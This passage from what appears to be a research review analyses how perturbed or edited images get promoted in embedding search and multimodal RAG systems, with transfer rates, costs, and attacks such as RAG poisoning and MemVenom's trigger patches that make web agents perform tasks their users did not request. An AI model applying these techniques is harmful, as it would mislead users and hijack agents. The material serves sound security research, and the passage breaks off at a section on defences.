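| General hub, three surrogates to ImageBind | 5,000 | 16/255 | top-1 rate | 0.02% | 85.1% | 76.9% |
| General hub, three surrogates to OpenCLIP-ViT | 5,000 | 16/255 | top-1 rate | 0.02% | 84.4% | 76.2% |
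| General hub, three surrogates to AudioCLIP | 5,000 | 16/255 | top-1 rate | 0.02% | 62.0% | 0.2% |
| General hub, three surrogates to OpenCLIP-RN50 | 5,000 | 16/255 | top-1 rate | 0.02% | 97.6% | 0.1% |
| Word hubs, ImageBind to OpenCLIP | 5,000 | 16/255 | top-1 rate | 0.02% | 28.6% | 26.1% |
| Cluster hubs, ImageBind to OpenCLIP | 5,000 | 16/255 | top-1 rate | 0.02% | 100% | 100% |
| Bird photo hub, OpenCLIP-ViT to Pinecone's demonstration | 200 | 16/255 | top-1 rate | 0.5% | not reported | 7.5% |

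For the word and cluster hubs, the white-box figure comes from ImageBind, the surrogate, because the paper reports none for the victim.

Reliable transfer depends more on two models having the same weights than on their belonging to the same family. Every case of near-complete survival involves ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT, which probably have the same image encoder. Where the weights differed, including a model from the target's family among the surrogates did not guarantee success. The hub's performance collapsed on AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP-RN50, even though each was a surrogate when the other was the target, but the hub partly succeeded in Pinecone's demonstration.

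The general hub's mean top-1 rate across the four models is 38%, but this average is misleading because the rate on each model was far from 38%.

### Do deployed systems draw on few encoders?

Zhang and colleagues accept that the surrogate has to resemble the victim, but they doubt that this requirement protects anyone. They argue that a small pool of encoders dominates real deployments, so attackers can often guess the architecture and include similar models among their surrogates. They give no figures for the size of the pool.

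The argument is strong if the pool is small and public. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-four chance of including the victim's exact encoder among three surrogates. The hub succeeds for about 77% of captions when the guess is right and almost none when it is wrong, so the expected top-1 rate is about 19%. A seller with several listings can do better by optimising each photo on a different public model, uploading them all, and seeing which one starts to appear in searches.

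Some recent research suggests that engineers keep choosing the same public encoder. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) used two models to represent current image search. One was OpenCLIP's ViT-H, the size that ImageBind contains, and the other was Titan, a commercial embedding service from Amazon that an industry partner had recommended.

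Titan is a problem for the argument because Amazon doesn't publish its weights. An attacker may guess correctly that a shop uses Titan and still be unable to add it to the surrogates. Other companies, including Google and Cohere, sell similar services. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026), a study of how much an image's vector reveals about the picture, tested Google's Gemini and a Cohere model, as well as Nomic and CLIP. Zhang and colleagues mention that the furniture shop Wayfair uses Google's embeddings. These examples show that a small pool can contain closed models, though not how common each model is.

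Fine-tuning is another difficulty for the attacker. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* reports that its altered images worked on the partly trained AudioCLIP but not on the finished one, even though the test was labelling, which is easier than search. A shop that fine-tunes a public model on its own product photos might unintentionally stop the attack from transferring in the same way. How much fine-tuning this would take is unknown, and light fine-tuning may leave the model similar enough to the public one for the attack to work.

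I find the reply convincing for engines that run a public model unchanged, as Pinecone's demonstration does. It is much weaker for other engines, because an attacker can guess a model's name without having its weights.

### Buying access to a closed model

An attacker can query a closed model by becoming a customer. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* tested this on Titan, again with labels instead of search results. Without further changes, only 3% of the images made on OpenCLIP models got the chosen label from Titan. The attacker then used those images as a starting point, sent altered versions to Titan, and kept the changes that brought the vector closer to the target. This raised the rate to 42%, compared with 30% for the same procedure without the OpenCLIP images as a starting point. The changes made on OpenCLIP evidently helped even when they weren't enough to get the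 label on their own.

The whole procedure cost about $1.08 per image. At the price the paper gives, $0.00006 per request, that pays for some 18,000 requests.

Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of random search to make hubs, with up to 100,000 trial images per hub and no surrogate. The search was least effective on ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT, where transfer had worked best, and the hub ranked first for only 0.7% of captions. On AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP-RN50, it ranked first for 4.6% and 5.0%, and reached the top ten for about 23%. These top-1 and top-ten rates are far below the white-box results but more than 20 times those of the transferred hub on the same two models.

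The attacker in this test needs the victim's vectors for each trial image and for the sample queries. A shop's search page doesn't reveal them, since it shows only the order of the results. But embedding services sell vectors to anyone, so a shop that rents its model from such a service is easier to attack this way than a shop with a private model.

The results for commercial services are incomplete. The Titan test measured labels, and the random search for hubs ran on public models that the researchers treated as closed. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) attacked search on eight embedding models, including commercial services, but with planted text instead of images. Making an image hub on Titan would be inexpensive, since 100,000 trial images would cost $6 at the price above.

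## What makes some promotions transfer and others fail?

Shared weights explain where the hub kept working, but not why an image that ranks first on one model ranks around 600th on a related one. In *You See What I Want You to See*, Xiao and Wang (2021) looked for the causes in a different kind of search engine, which compares images by short binary codes. Their attacker adds altered images to the database so that people who search for one thing see another, such as an advertisement.

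### Search by binary codes

Deep hashing turns each image into a code of K bits, each −1 or +1. The network's last layer outputs K numbers, and the engine keeps only their signs. The distance between two images, called the Hamming distance, is the number of bits in which their codes differ:

D(x, y) = ½ ( K − h(x) · h(y) )

Here h(x) is the code of image x. Two identical codes have a dot product of K and a distance of zero. Each differing bit lowers the product by two and so raises the distance by one. Such codes take little storage and are quick to compare.

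The engine returns every stored image within a set distance (five bits in Xiao and Wang's tests) of the query, so a query can return thousands of images or none.

The attacker picks a target image from another category and uses PGD to move the altered image's code towards the target's. Signs have no useful gradient, so PGD works on the network's numerical outputs before the engine reduces them to signs. Xiao and Wang used 100 categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and let each pixel value change by up to 32/255, twice the limit used for the hubs.

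### Codes that land near nothing

In a preliminary test, Xiao and Wang used a ResNet-152 to alter images and then tried them on a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 gave the images the attacker's chosen label about 10% of the time when both networks were ordinary classifiers, but the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time when both were hashing networks.

Xiao and Wang's explanation is that a classifier must choose some class for every image, so the attack succeeds as soon as the target class scores slightly higher than the others. A hash code, by contrast, can land where no other image's code is within five bits. Most of the space is empty in this sense. With 48-bit codes, for example, only about seven in a billion possible codes lie within five bits of a given one, so an altered image whose code is somewhat off on the victim model will usually match nothing.

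The gap between classifiers and hashing is less clear than the comparison suggests, because the 10% depends on the attack method. In their supplement, Xiao and Wang report that plain PGD transferred between those two classifiers 2.3% of the time. The rate rose to 8.9% with varied inputs and momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step. PGD averaged 0.93% across all pairs of eight classifiers and 0.52% across pairs of six hashing networks, and the hashing figure leaves out the images that transfer most easily. Empty space may matter less than the difficulty of steering an unknown model towards any particular target.

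An engine that ranks its whole gallery gives every image a place in the list. But if an image moves in the right direction and only reaches place 600, users are no more likely to see it than if the engine had never returned it.

### Images that start close to the target

The best sign that an image would transfer was its distance from the target on the surrogate model before it was altered. Xiao and Wang call two images a vulnerable pair if they start between 6 and 18 bits apart, too far for the engine to match them but closer than most pairs. With PGD, 11.05% of these pairs transferred on average, about 21 times the rate for other pairs. In one comparison, the altered images of vulnerable pairs still ended up around 16 bits from the target on the victim model, compared with 25 for the other pairs and a matching threshold of five.

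Two models trained for similar purposes probably rate roughly the same pictures as similar. A photo near the target on the surrogate is then likely to be near it on the victim too, and needs a smaller perturbation. Successful transfer is therefore partly due to the choice of photo rather than the perturbation. A few photos may even have been within the victim's threshold before they were perturbed.

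The supplement's examples of advertisements fit this reading. The category closest to an advertisement for beer or soda was lotion, because most pictures of lotion contain bottles. Other pairings looked arbitrary, such as an Android phone with leopards or clogs, and Xiao and Wang found that these were less likely to succeed. The seller of kettles can therefore choose toasters over dogs as a target without access to the shop's model.

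Some promotions transfer without any invisible perturbation. The attack in *Vis-Poison* (2026) edits part of what an image shows and leaves the rest intact. Different engines that each represent text and images in a shared space still retrieved the edited pictures from among 30,000 MS COCO photographs 67% to 84% of the time. Any competent model can recognise visible content, whereas a faint perturbation transfers only if it exploits something the models happen to have in common.

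### Images that survive random noise

Xiao and Wang's other predictor is how much random noise an altered image can take before the attack stops working on the surrogate. They picture the images that match the target as a region in the space of all possible images. An altered image just inside the region's edge may fall outside it on a slightly different model, because the edge may be in a different place. An image deep inside the region has a better chance of matching on both models.

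Researchers can't map such a region directly, so they probe it by adding random noise at right angles to the perturbation and checking whether the surrogate still matches the image to the target. They search for the largest amount of noise at which most of the altered images still match. The table shows the results for three existing methods at a perturbation budget of 32/255. Noise tolerance is the share of attacks that still worked on the surrogate after noise of up to 32/255.

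| Method | Noise tolerance | Transfer, vulnerable pairs | Transfer, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.4% | 11.05% | 0.52% |
| Varied inputs | 82.3% | 11.33% | 0.55% |
| Varied inputs and momentum | 99.6% | 11.61% | 0.87% |

The three methods rank in the same order in every column, as Xiao and Wang predicted. But three methods are a small sample, and the effect on vulnerable pairs is tiny. Adding momentum to varied inputs made the altered images almost unaffected by this much noise but raised their transfer rate by only about 0.3 percentage points.

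Their own attack builds noise tolerance into the loss. For a stored image c, a perturbation r and a target q, it looks for

minimise D(c + r, q), while the average of D(c + r + n, q) over random noise n is at most 5

At each step, the attack draws one to eight noise samples and measures how far the noisy copies are from the target. While they remain outside the threshold, it increases the weight of this condition in the loss. It then repeats this with other noise levels and keeps the version that tolerates the most noise on the surrogate.

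This raised the average transfer rate to 16.85% for vulnerable pairs and 1.82% for the others. Xiao and Wang describe the gain over PGD as 1.2 to 3 times, depending on the models. For vulnerable pairs, the transfer rate was higher than PGD's in 29 of the 30 combinations of surrogate and victim. The exception was DenseNet-161 to ResNet-152, where the rate fell from 30.0% to 19.4%. For the other pairs, half of the total success came from one surrogate, ResNet-152, and the average without it is 1.1%.

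An attacker who makes a hundred images for well-chosen targets could thus expect about 17 to work instead of 11. That may be enough for a spammer, who can upload all hundred, but a seller with one photo and a fixed target gains much less.

### Counting what the altered image retrieves

None of these rates was measured by placing the altered image in the gallery and running users' searches. Xiao and Wang search with the altered image itself and count a success if the victim returns at least ten images of the target category. Hamming distance is the same in both directions, so if the altered image retrieves a photo of a toaster, searching with that photo would also retrieve the altered image.

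This holds for an engine that returns everything within a threshold, but not for a ranked top-k list, because two images can rank very differently in each other's results. Suppose the altered image is five bits from a shopper's photo and 300 images of real toasters are closer. A threshold engine returns all 301 images, but one that shows only ten results leaves out the altered image.

The threshold of ten images is also low. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs in a typical category, and Xiao and Wang used all of them as the database. An attack can therefore count as a success even if fewer than 1% of the category's photos would retrieve the altered image. The success rates measure how often at least a few searches would find the image, rather than the share of searches that would, which is what a seller cares about.

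### Related surrogates

Xiao and Wang report higher transfer within the ResNet family and cite earlier work that found gradients point in more similar directions within a family. Their results support this for pairs that start far apart. With the noise-based attack, perturbations made on ResNet-152 transferred to ResNet-101 14.4% of the time, while those made on DenseNet-161, which is from another family, never transferred to either ResNet.

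For vulnerable pairs, however, where the image and the target are already similar, model family is a poor guide to transfer. PGD images made on DenseNet-161 succeeded 30.0% of the time on ResNet-152, compared with 12.3% for images made on ResNet-101. Images made on the ResNets rarely worked on DenseNet-161. Some of this may be because each surrogate has its own set of vulnerable pairs, and some sets may be easier than others.

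Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, found a similar imbalance among CLIP models when they tried to cause arbitrary errors. Perturbations made on vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, also worked on convolutional networks such as ResNets, but perturbations made on ResNets worked poorly on transformers. The hub failed almost completely on OpenCLIP-RN50, a ResNet, even though these results suggest it should have transferred there from the transformers among its surrogates. Causing an error evidently requires much less agreement between models than moving an image to a chosen place in the embedding space.

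### More surrogates

Optimising on several surrogates is meant to prevent a form of overfitting. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, point out that models differ in architecture, training objective and data, and so rely on different visual features. A perturbation tuned to one model can depend on features that another model doesn't use. A perturbation that has to work on several models at once can depend less on such features. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) gives the same reason for using three CLIP models in an attack that changes how an AI agent describes a picture.

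The method takes a lot of computation because every step needs a gradient from every surrogate. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* reduces this by switching to a different surrogate at each step. Huang and colleagues extend the idea to collections of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP models, using only a quarter of them at each step and favouring those that the perturbation fools least. The number of surrogates matters more than how they are chosen. In their tests of arbitrary errors, the success rate was 48.4% with one surrogate, 66.9% with random selection from 16, and 69.2% when selection from 16 favoured the models that were harder to fool.

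They also tested a targeted version in a gallery, which is rare in recent work on CLIP. For each target sentence, they made one perturbation meant to work on any photo, with a budget of 12/255. They added it to a random photo among 3,900 from MS COCO, searched with the target sentence, and recorded the photo's rank. The table gives averages over ten sentences and nine victim models, none of which was a surrogate.

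| Surrogates | Photo labelled with the target sentence | Place in gallery of 3,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 75.8% | 233.0 |
| 32 | 79.7% | 206.0 |
| 64 | 80.4% | 167.5 |

By chance, a photo's average place would be about 1,950, so the perturbation moves it most of the way up the list on models the attacker has never used. Using more surrogates raises it further, but quadrupling their number gained only 65 places, and place 168 is still far from the first page. Huang and colleagues give no top-k rates for the promoted photo, so we don't know how often it reached the first page.

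The labelling results look much better, but labelling is the easier test, and success still depends on how many classes compete. With 64 surrogates, the success rate was 100.0% on a dataset with ten classes and 57.2% on ImageNet, which has 1,000, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

Some features of the gallery test make promotion look easier than it would be in a shop. One target sentence describes a great white shark flying over a bridge, which few everyday photographs can match. In a shop, an image promoted for toaster searches would have to compete with real toasters. The test also requires success on only one sentence, while the general hub had to rank high for captions on every subject. But a perturbation made for one particular photo would probably do better than one that has to work on all of them.

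Other recent attacks on CLIP-type models don't test whether an image can be promoted in a gallery. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses a single CLIP surrogate and applies strong random transformations to every image during the optimisation, so that the perturbation can't depend on exact pixel positions. It targets models that assign text labels. Zhang, Bai and Huang measure search results, but their attack pushes matching images and captions apart rather than promoting an image. In Xiao and Wang's experiments, varying the inputs alone did little to improve transfer.

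### A high score on the surrogate

An attacker without access to the victim model might measure progress by the image's similarity to the target on a surrogate model. In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) tested whether this score predicts results on other models. They altered photographs to match the name of a chosen class on one of six encoders, then ran the altered photographs through an independent 1,000-class ResNet-50 classifier.

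On ordinary CLIP, the score did not predict the classifier's evidence for the target, with a correlation between −0.04 and zero. A longer PGD run at 64/255 raised the average similarity from 0.49 to 0.63, but that evidence weakened slightly.

Four of the encoders were versions of CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial images to make them less sensitive to small perturbations, which is called adversarial training. These were better surrogates, even though the altered images scored lower on them. The table compares ordinary CLIP with one of the four, TeCoA, by how often the target class was among the classifier's top five, which would happen by chance for 0.5% of images.

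| Budget | Ordinary CLIP | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 16/255 | 1.0% | 12.3% |
| 64/255 | 1.3% | 29.3% |

A likely reason is that faint patterns hardly change the vector an adversarially trained model computes for an image. To raise the similarity, PGD has to produce something that resembles the target, and other models can detect that resemblance too. Yang and Zhou consider this explanation consistent with their results but did not test it. The similarity score was also somewhat informative on these models, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.51.

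The benefit of a larger budget therefore depends on the surrogate. Raising the limit from 16/255 to 64/255 had almost no effect on the rate with ordinary CLIP but more than doubled it with TeCoA. However, 64/255 is a quarter of a pixel's full range, and a change that large could easily spoil a product photo. Even with TeCoA at this limit, the altered images gave the classifier less evidence of the target, on average, than an equal blend of the original and a real picture of the target.

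The classifier differs from CLIP in both architecture and training, so this is a harder test than moving an image between two CLIP models. Yang and Zhou did not test search. No one seems to have used an adversarially trained surrogate to make a hub and then inserted it into another model's gallery, though it is an obvious experiment given their results.

### Scoring trial images on the victim's encoder

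An attacker who can get vectors from the victim's own encoder doesn't need the promotion to transfer. Zhang and colleagues made hubs by random search, with up to 100,000 trial images each. Depending on the model, these hubs reached the top ten for 15% to 23% of captions and had a median rank between 42 and 121 in the gallery of 5,000. On AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP-RN50, their median rank was far better than the transferred hub's.

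Results varied widely between hubs. On ImageBind, the top-ten rate averaged 15.2% with a standard deviation of 16.1 points, so many hubs must have done much worse than average and a few much better. An attacker who can score images on the victim's encoder can tell which hubs worked and upload only those.

Starting the search from images made on surrogates helped with labels on Titan. It might also help with hubs, since even a hub that transfers badly is already much of the way to a successful one. Zhang and colleagues leave this combination to future work.

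Xiao and Wang tried the same search algorithm on their hashing engines, but their attacker saw only the returned images. Its success rate was between 0% and 0.7% for a chosen target category, but at least 98% when the aim was only to ruin the results of an altered query. They argue that the targeted attack failed because of the empty space between codes. Once a trial image lands there, the engine returns nothing, so the search has no signal for whether the next change is an improvement. Comparing vectors avoids this problem because every trial image gets a similarity score, however far it is from the target.

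A seller is in much the same position when a ranked list shows only the first page, because a photo that climbs from place 2,500 to place 600 produces no visible change. Li and colleagues fooled Bing with few searches, but they were altering the query and trying to displace results they could already see. A seller would have to get a photo close to the first page before the search results could guide further changes, and would have to upload each trial photo and wait for the shop to index it.

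## Does promotion work when a language model reads the retrieved images?

A person searching for pictures can skip a result that doesn't belong. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model reads the results, and the person sees only its answer. When someone asks a question, such as how often a machine needs oil, the search engine compares it with the items in its gallery and passes the closest few to the model along with the question. In multimodal RAG, some of those items are images, and the model is a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text.

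An attacker who inserts an image into such a gallery has to meet two conditions. The engine must retrieve the image for the chosen queries, and the image must then change the model's answer. The chance of success is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes, if retrieved)

The attack can succeed no more often than the search engine retrieves the promoted image, however reliably that image misleads the model. The search step uses the same kinds of embedding models as ordinary image search, but small differences in rank matter more. A shopper may scroll to the tenth result, while the model reads only the first k results, and some systems set k to one. In those systems, a promoted image must rank first to have any effect, and it is then the only evidence the model gets.

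### One altered page among a thousand

Shereen and colleagues attacked document engines that were part of RAG systems. These engines store each page as a screenshot, which keeps the charts and tables that text extraction tends to lose. The hardest of several tests was making one page rank first for every query. The main gallery has 1,000 pages and comes with 100 questions about artificial intelligence, each answered by exactly one page. The attacker takes a page that answers none of them, changes its pixel values by at most 8/255, and inserts the page into the gallery. The attacker also has sample questions, answers and pages from the same source.

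The loss for the altered page c combines the two conditions:

L(c) = 2 · L_R(c) + L_G(c)

L_R(c) = Σ_{other q} S(q, c) − Σ_{target q} S(q, c)

Here S(q, c) is the similarity the engine uses to rank the page for query q. L_G is low when the language model, given the page, is likely to write the attacker's answer. PGD takes 250 steps to find one set of pixel changes that both raises S and lowers L_G.

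The first sum in L_R pushes the page away from queries the attacker doesn't want it to match. This seems to have worked, because the engine never retrieved the page for an unrelated question. It may also have made promotion harder, because all 100 questions are about the same field and it is difficult to move a page towards one of them while moving it away from the rest.

Shereen and colleagues tested three retrievers, their term for the embedding models used for search: CLIP-L (the large version of CLIP), ColPali and GME. They paired each with three small vision-language models. The table shows how often the altered page ranked first when the attacker had the parameters of both the retriever and the language model.

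| Target | CLIP-L | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 100% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Two unrelated queries | 100% | 50–60% | 40–50% |
| Five related queries | 80–88% | 12–20% | 20–24% |
| All queries, tested on unseen ones | 90–98% | 0% | 0% |

The one-query rates come from a single question and five starting pages, so the difference between 40% and 60% is one page. The ranges therefore don't show that one language model makes promotion easier than another. On ColPali and GME, the page reached the top five in at least four of the five runs, which would be enough to reach the language model in a system that passes it five pages.

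The single-query attack gave different results on a second gallery of 1,538 pages from company sustainability reports, where the altered page ranked first every time on all three retrievers. The competition was weaker in this gallery, since ColPali and GME put a relevant page first for only 48% and 46% of ordinary queries, compared with 67% and 58% in the main gallery. How well these two models resist a single-query attack seems to depend on the query and the gallery. They resisted the all-query attack more consistently. Its success rate against them was at most 5% on the second gallery, compared with 71% to 73% against CLIP-L.

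On CLIP-L, the all-query attack does far more damage to a system that reads one page than to one that reads five. In the main gallery, the share of queries with the right page ranked first fell from 21% to between 2% and 4%. The share with the right page in the top five fell by only one percentage point, from 44%. A model that reads five pages would receive the right page almost as often as before, but it would also receive the altered one.

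### Changing the retriever

None of these promotions worked on a different retriever. When Shereen and colleagues optimised a page on one retriever and language model and tested it on a system that used neither, the page never reached the top five. The result was the same when they optimised it on several models at once but left out the tested system's. Three retrievers, three language models and five starting pages make 45 altered pages for the single target query. If they tried each page on both of the other retrievers, all 90 attempts failed.

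They also tested changing only one of the two components. With the same retriever and a different language model, the page ranked first 76% of the time for one query. The engine ranks the page before the language model receives it, so this isn't transfer in any useful sense. The 76% is the average of the nine white-box rates for one query. With a different retriever and the same language model, the page would usually have produced something close to the attacker's answer, but the engine never retrieved it.

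Including the victim's own models among the surrogates helped less here than with the general hub on ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT. For one query, the page still ranked first every time on CLIP-L, but only 40% of the time on ColPali and never on GME. For all queries, the rate on CLIP-L dropped from at least 90% to 7%.

The likely reason is that one small perturbation had to work on three very different retrievers and three language models. The hub had twice the perturbation budget and did not have to influence a language model. Adding surrogates raises the chance that one of them is the victim model, but it can weaken the attack on each of them.

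These three retrievers are unusually different from one another, so the zeros don't show how well a page made for one version of CLIP would work on another. The nearly blank SPOOK images offer some evidence, although they were queries rather than stored images. According to *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026), images made on one version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, had their targets as the top match 93.9% of the time on that model but only 1.1% of the time on another version, ViT-B/32. Images made on ViT-B/32 succeeded on ViT-B/16 0.4% of the time. Images made on ViT-B/16 succeeded 0.6% of the time on DINOv3, which is not a version of CLIP, so the related model was hardly easier to fool than the unrelated one.

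### Images made on request

Shereen and colleagues also tried a method that needs no gradients. They asked two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, to draw an image that the system would retrieve for a given question and that would lead to a given wrong answer. The image didn't have to look like a document page or stay close to an original. The table shows how often these images ranked first for one query, next to the results for the optimised page.

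| Image | CLIP-L | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn by Gemini | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Drawn by GPT-5 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Page optimised on the same retriever | 100% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Page optimised on other retrievers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini's images did at least as well on every retriever as the pages PGD had optimised for that retriever. Shereen and colleagues attribute this to words in the pictures, which both the retriever and the language model can read. A picture showing all or much of the user's question matches that question well on any model that can read text in images. GPT-5's images ranked first less often but were better at producing the wrong answer.

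The attacker in this test knew more than a complete outsider would. The published prompt includes the names of the dataset, the retriever and the language model. Those names probably helped little, because an image generator can't compute CLIP's vectors from its name. The exact wording of the question is more useful, and a real attacker would often have to guess it.

With more than one question, the method soon stopped working. For two unrelated questions, the images ranked first 48% of the time. Gemini's images ranked first exactly 50% of the time on every retriever, as would happen if each image matched one of the two questions and missed the other. For five related questions, the images ranked first only 1% of the time and reached the top five only 8% of the time. For all questions, they never ranked first.

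The 1% is surprising, since an ordinary page on a topic often matches several related questions. The type of answer the attacker wanted may have contributed, along with the number of questions. In the tests with one and two questions, the attacker wanted specific wrong answers, presumably about the same subjects as the questions. In the test with five, the attacker wanted the model to reply to all of them with the same refusal, "I will not reply to you!" An image designed to produce that sentence is probably less likely to contain anything about the topic. A fairer test would use on-topic answers throughout and vary only the number of questions.

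In PGD's five-query test, the perturbed page had to make the model give the same refusal, and it still ranked first for at least 80% of the target queries on CLIP-L. A perturbation can bring a page close to questions unrelated to its visible content.

### Editing a picture that already fits

The attack in *Vis-Poison* starts from an image that is already relevant to the question. When the question is what Rembrandt is holding in his self-portrait as Saint Paul, the attacker changes the book in his hands to a sword. The rest of the picture stays the same, so it still matches a question about that painting, but it now shows the model a sword.

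The procedure uses three AI models. A planner is given the question, the chosen wrong answer and the original image, and writes an editing instruction. An image editor applies the instruction, and a verifier checks whether the result supports the wrong answer. About 73% of the images passed this check on the first attempt, and the retrieval tests use only images that passed. No step uses the victim's embedding model or is designed to raise the image's rank.

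The tests cover 1,260 questions, each with its own edited image. The table shows how often that image ranked first among photographs from MS COCO.

| Retriever | 1,000 stored images | 10,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 88.7% | 74.6% | 66.8% |
| SigLIP-large | 92.6% | 82.1% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 94.6% | 88.6% | 84.1% |

With 30,000 photographs from another collection, Flickr30k, the rates were between 70.9% and 87.7%. The edited images also worked on engines that have a model write a caption for each stored image and compare the query with the captions rather than the pictures. Depending on the captioning model, the edited image ranked first for 57% to 80% of questions with 30,000 MS COCO images, and for 67% to 88% with Flickr30k. Captions tend to describe the main subject and leave out the altered detail. A perturbation optimised on an embedding model would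 have to affect the captioning model instead, which it wasn't made to do.

These rates probably overstate how often the attack would work on a real collection. The questions are about particular birds, buildings, coins and paintings, while the galleries contain everyday photographs. The edited image therefore rarely competes with another picture of the same subject, and apparently never with its own unedited original. An encyclopaedia's image collection would also contain the original. The two images would have similar vectors, since the cosine distance between them was below 0.2 for 98.9% of a sample of 180 pairs. Small differences would decide which ranked first, and a system that passes only one picture to the model might well pass on the original.

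Once the engine retrieved the edited image, the language model's answer usually matched what the image showed, often even when the model could answer the question correctly without any image.

### What carries over and what it can reach

Good retrievers roughly agree on what a picture shows, so an image that ranks high because of its visible content should rank nearly as high on another model. It may rank higher if that model is more accurate. In the *Vis-Poison* tests, the edited images did worst on CLIP, the oldest of the three retrievers, and best on Qwen3-VL-Embedding, the newest.

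Making an image's content relevant works across models, but only for queries the image suits. A perturbation can raise an image's rank for queries of every kind, as the general hub did, but usually on only one model. An attacker who wanted to influence 100 different questions on an unknown system would probably need something like 100 edited pictures, while one altered page might be enough on a system known to use CLIP-L.

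Adding relevant content to an image also gives the attacker no advantage over honest images of the same thing. If a kettle seller put a toaster in the background of a photo, every shop's search engine would detect it, but the photo would still rank below most pictures that show only a toaster. A narrow factual question is an easier target because few stored images suit it. This may be why attacks that rely on relevant content do so well in tests of RAG, and it suggests that the same success rates wouldn't hold in a shop with thousands of photos for every popular search.

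### When the query includes a picture

The two methods can also work together. *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) attacked systems whose queries and stored items each pair an image with a text. For example, a user might send a photo of the White House and ask which building it shows, and the attacker might want the answer to be Buckingham Palace. The attacker knows the user's photo and question, and inserts five pairs for each query. The engine passes the three closest pairs to the language model.

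In the version that uses a perturbation, a language model writes a description that supports the wrong answer, and an image generator draws a matching picture. The attacker puts the user's question, word for word, at the start of the description. PGD then changes the picture by up to 32/255 to move the inserted pair's combined vector closer to the query's.

Liu and colleagues removed these components in turn, which separates the effect of the perturbation from that of the copied question. The table gives the retrieval rates for 50 queries on each of two galleries, InfoSeek with 481,782 pairs and OVEN with 335,135. The attacker inserted five pairs but there were only three places to fill, so the rate appears to be the share of those places that the attacker's pairs took.

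| Inserted pair | InfoSeek | OVEN |
|---|---|---|
| No copied question, no perturbation | 1% | 3% |
| Copied question only | 31% | 31% |
| Perturbation only | 42% | 71% |
| Both | 97% | 95% |

The perturbation alone raised the rate from almost zero to 42% on one gallery and 71% on the other, more than the copied question did on either. On InfoSeek, combining the two raised the rate by more than the sum of their separate gains. The copied question probably brings the pair close enough to the query for the perturbation to lift it above the honest pairs.

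With a smaller budget of 8/255, the full attack still took 89% of the places on InfoSeek and 83% on OVEN. Aiming at the whole query helped. When the attacker moved the picture towards the user's photo alone and didn't copy the question, the rates were 19% and 63%, compared with 42% and 71% when the target was the combined vector of photo and question.

These are high rates in large galleries, but the attacker had the retriever's parameters and knew each query exactly. The paper also reports rates of 97%, 90% and 80% for three retrievers on InfoSeek, and presents this as a test of transfer. However, the perturbation attack assumes full access to the retriever, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the lower rates may reflect settings that suit one retriever better than another. They therefore probably optimised the images separately for each retriever, so the 80% isn't evidence that a perturbation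 works on a retriever it wasn't optimised for.

Their simpler attack works across different retrievers. The attacker inserts a copy of the user's own photo with the misleading text, instead of perturbing a generated picture. This took 98% to 100% of the places on all three retrievers and required no access to any of them. An exact copy has the same image vector as the query photo on every model, so it is the extreme case of relevance by content. The attack also has the narrowest reach, because the attacker needs the exact photo that the user will send. That is plausible for a famous picture that many people copy from the web, but not for a snapshot that a shopper has just taken of a lamp.

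### A patch on both sides of the search

*MemVenom* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that an optimised image transfers between retrievers, which seems at first to contradict this pattern. The paper studies web agents, which are programs that use a vision-language model to operate websites. Some agents store screenshots and notes from earlier tasks and retrieve the ones that resemble the current page. Zhang, Sun and colleagues planted false memories in such a store to make the agent carry out an extra task that its user hadn't requested.

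The attacker optimises only a patch of the image, called a trigger, which goes in a fixed place on the screenshot that the agent sees. This screenshot is the query. The attacker chooses the patch so that different screenshots carrying it have vectors close to each other and far from those of ordinary screenshots and existing memories. The attacker then stores the patched screenshot whose vector is nearest the centre of this group as part of the false memory.

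The patch is therefore in both the stored image and the query. When it was on the page the agent was viewing, the agent retrieved the false memory more than 90% of the time in 47 of 48 combinations of agent, language model and extra task. Without the patch, the agent rarely retrieved it. This makes the attack hard to notice, but it also requires the attacker to control part of the page as well as part of the agent's memory, which a seller who can only upload a product photo can't do.

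Zhang, Sun and colleagues optimised the patch on one retriever, then tested it on that retriever and on others. They describe retrieval as strong on the original retriever and transfer to the others as "non-trivial". They conclude that the patch exploits visual features the retrievers share.

A simpler explanation is that the stored image ranks high because it shares visible content with the query, much as the copied photo did in *Poisoned-MRAG*. Two screenshots with the same patch in the same place resemble each other, and any competent image model should detect at least part of that resemblance. A test of candidate-side transfer would patch only the stored screenshot, not the agent's page. The false memory rarely surfaced on unpatched pages even when the attacker had optimised the patch on the agent's own retriever, so there was hardly any promotion of that kind to transfer.

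## What can the operator of a gallery do?

The operator can lower a promoted image's score when the engine ranks its results, or try to remove the perturbation before the model processes the image. The operator can also retrain the model or check the search results. How much any of these defences helps depends on the attacker, who can optimise the perturbation to get past a defence they know about.

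### Lowering the score of images that match too much

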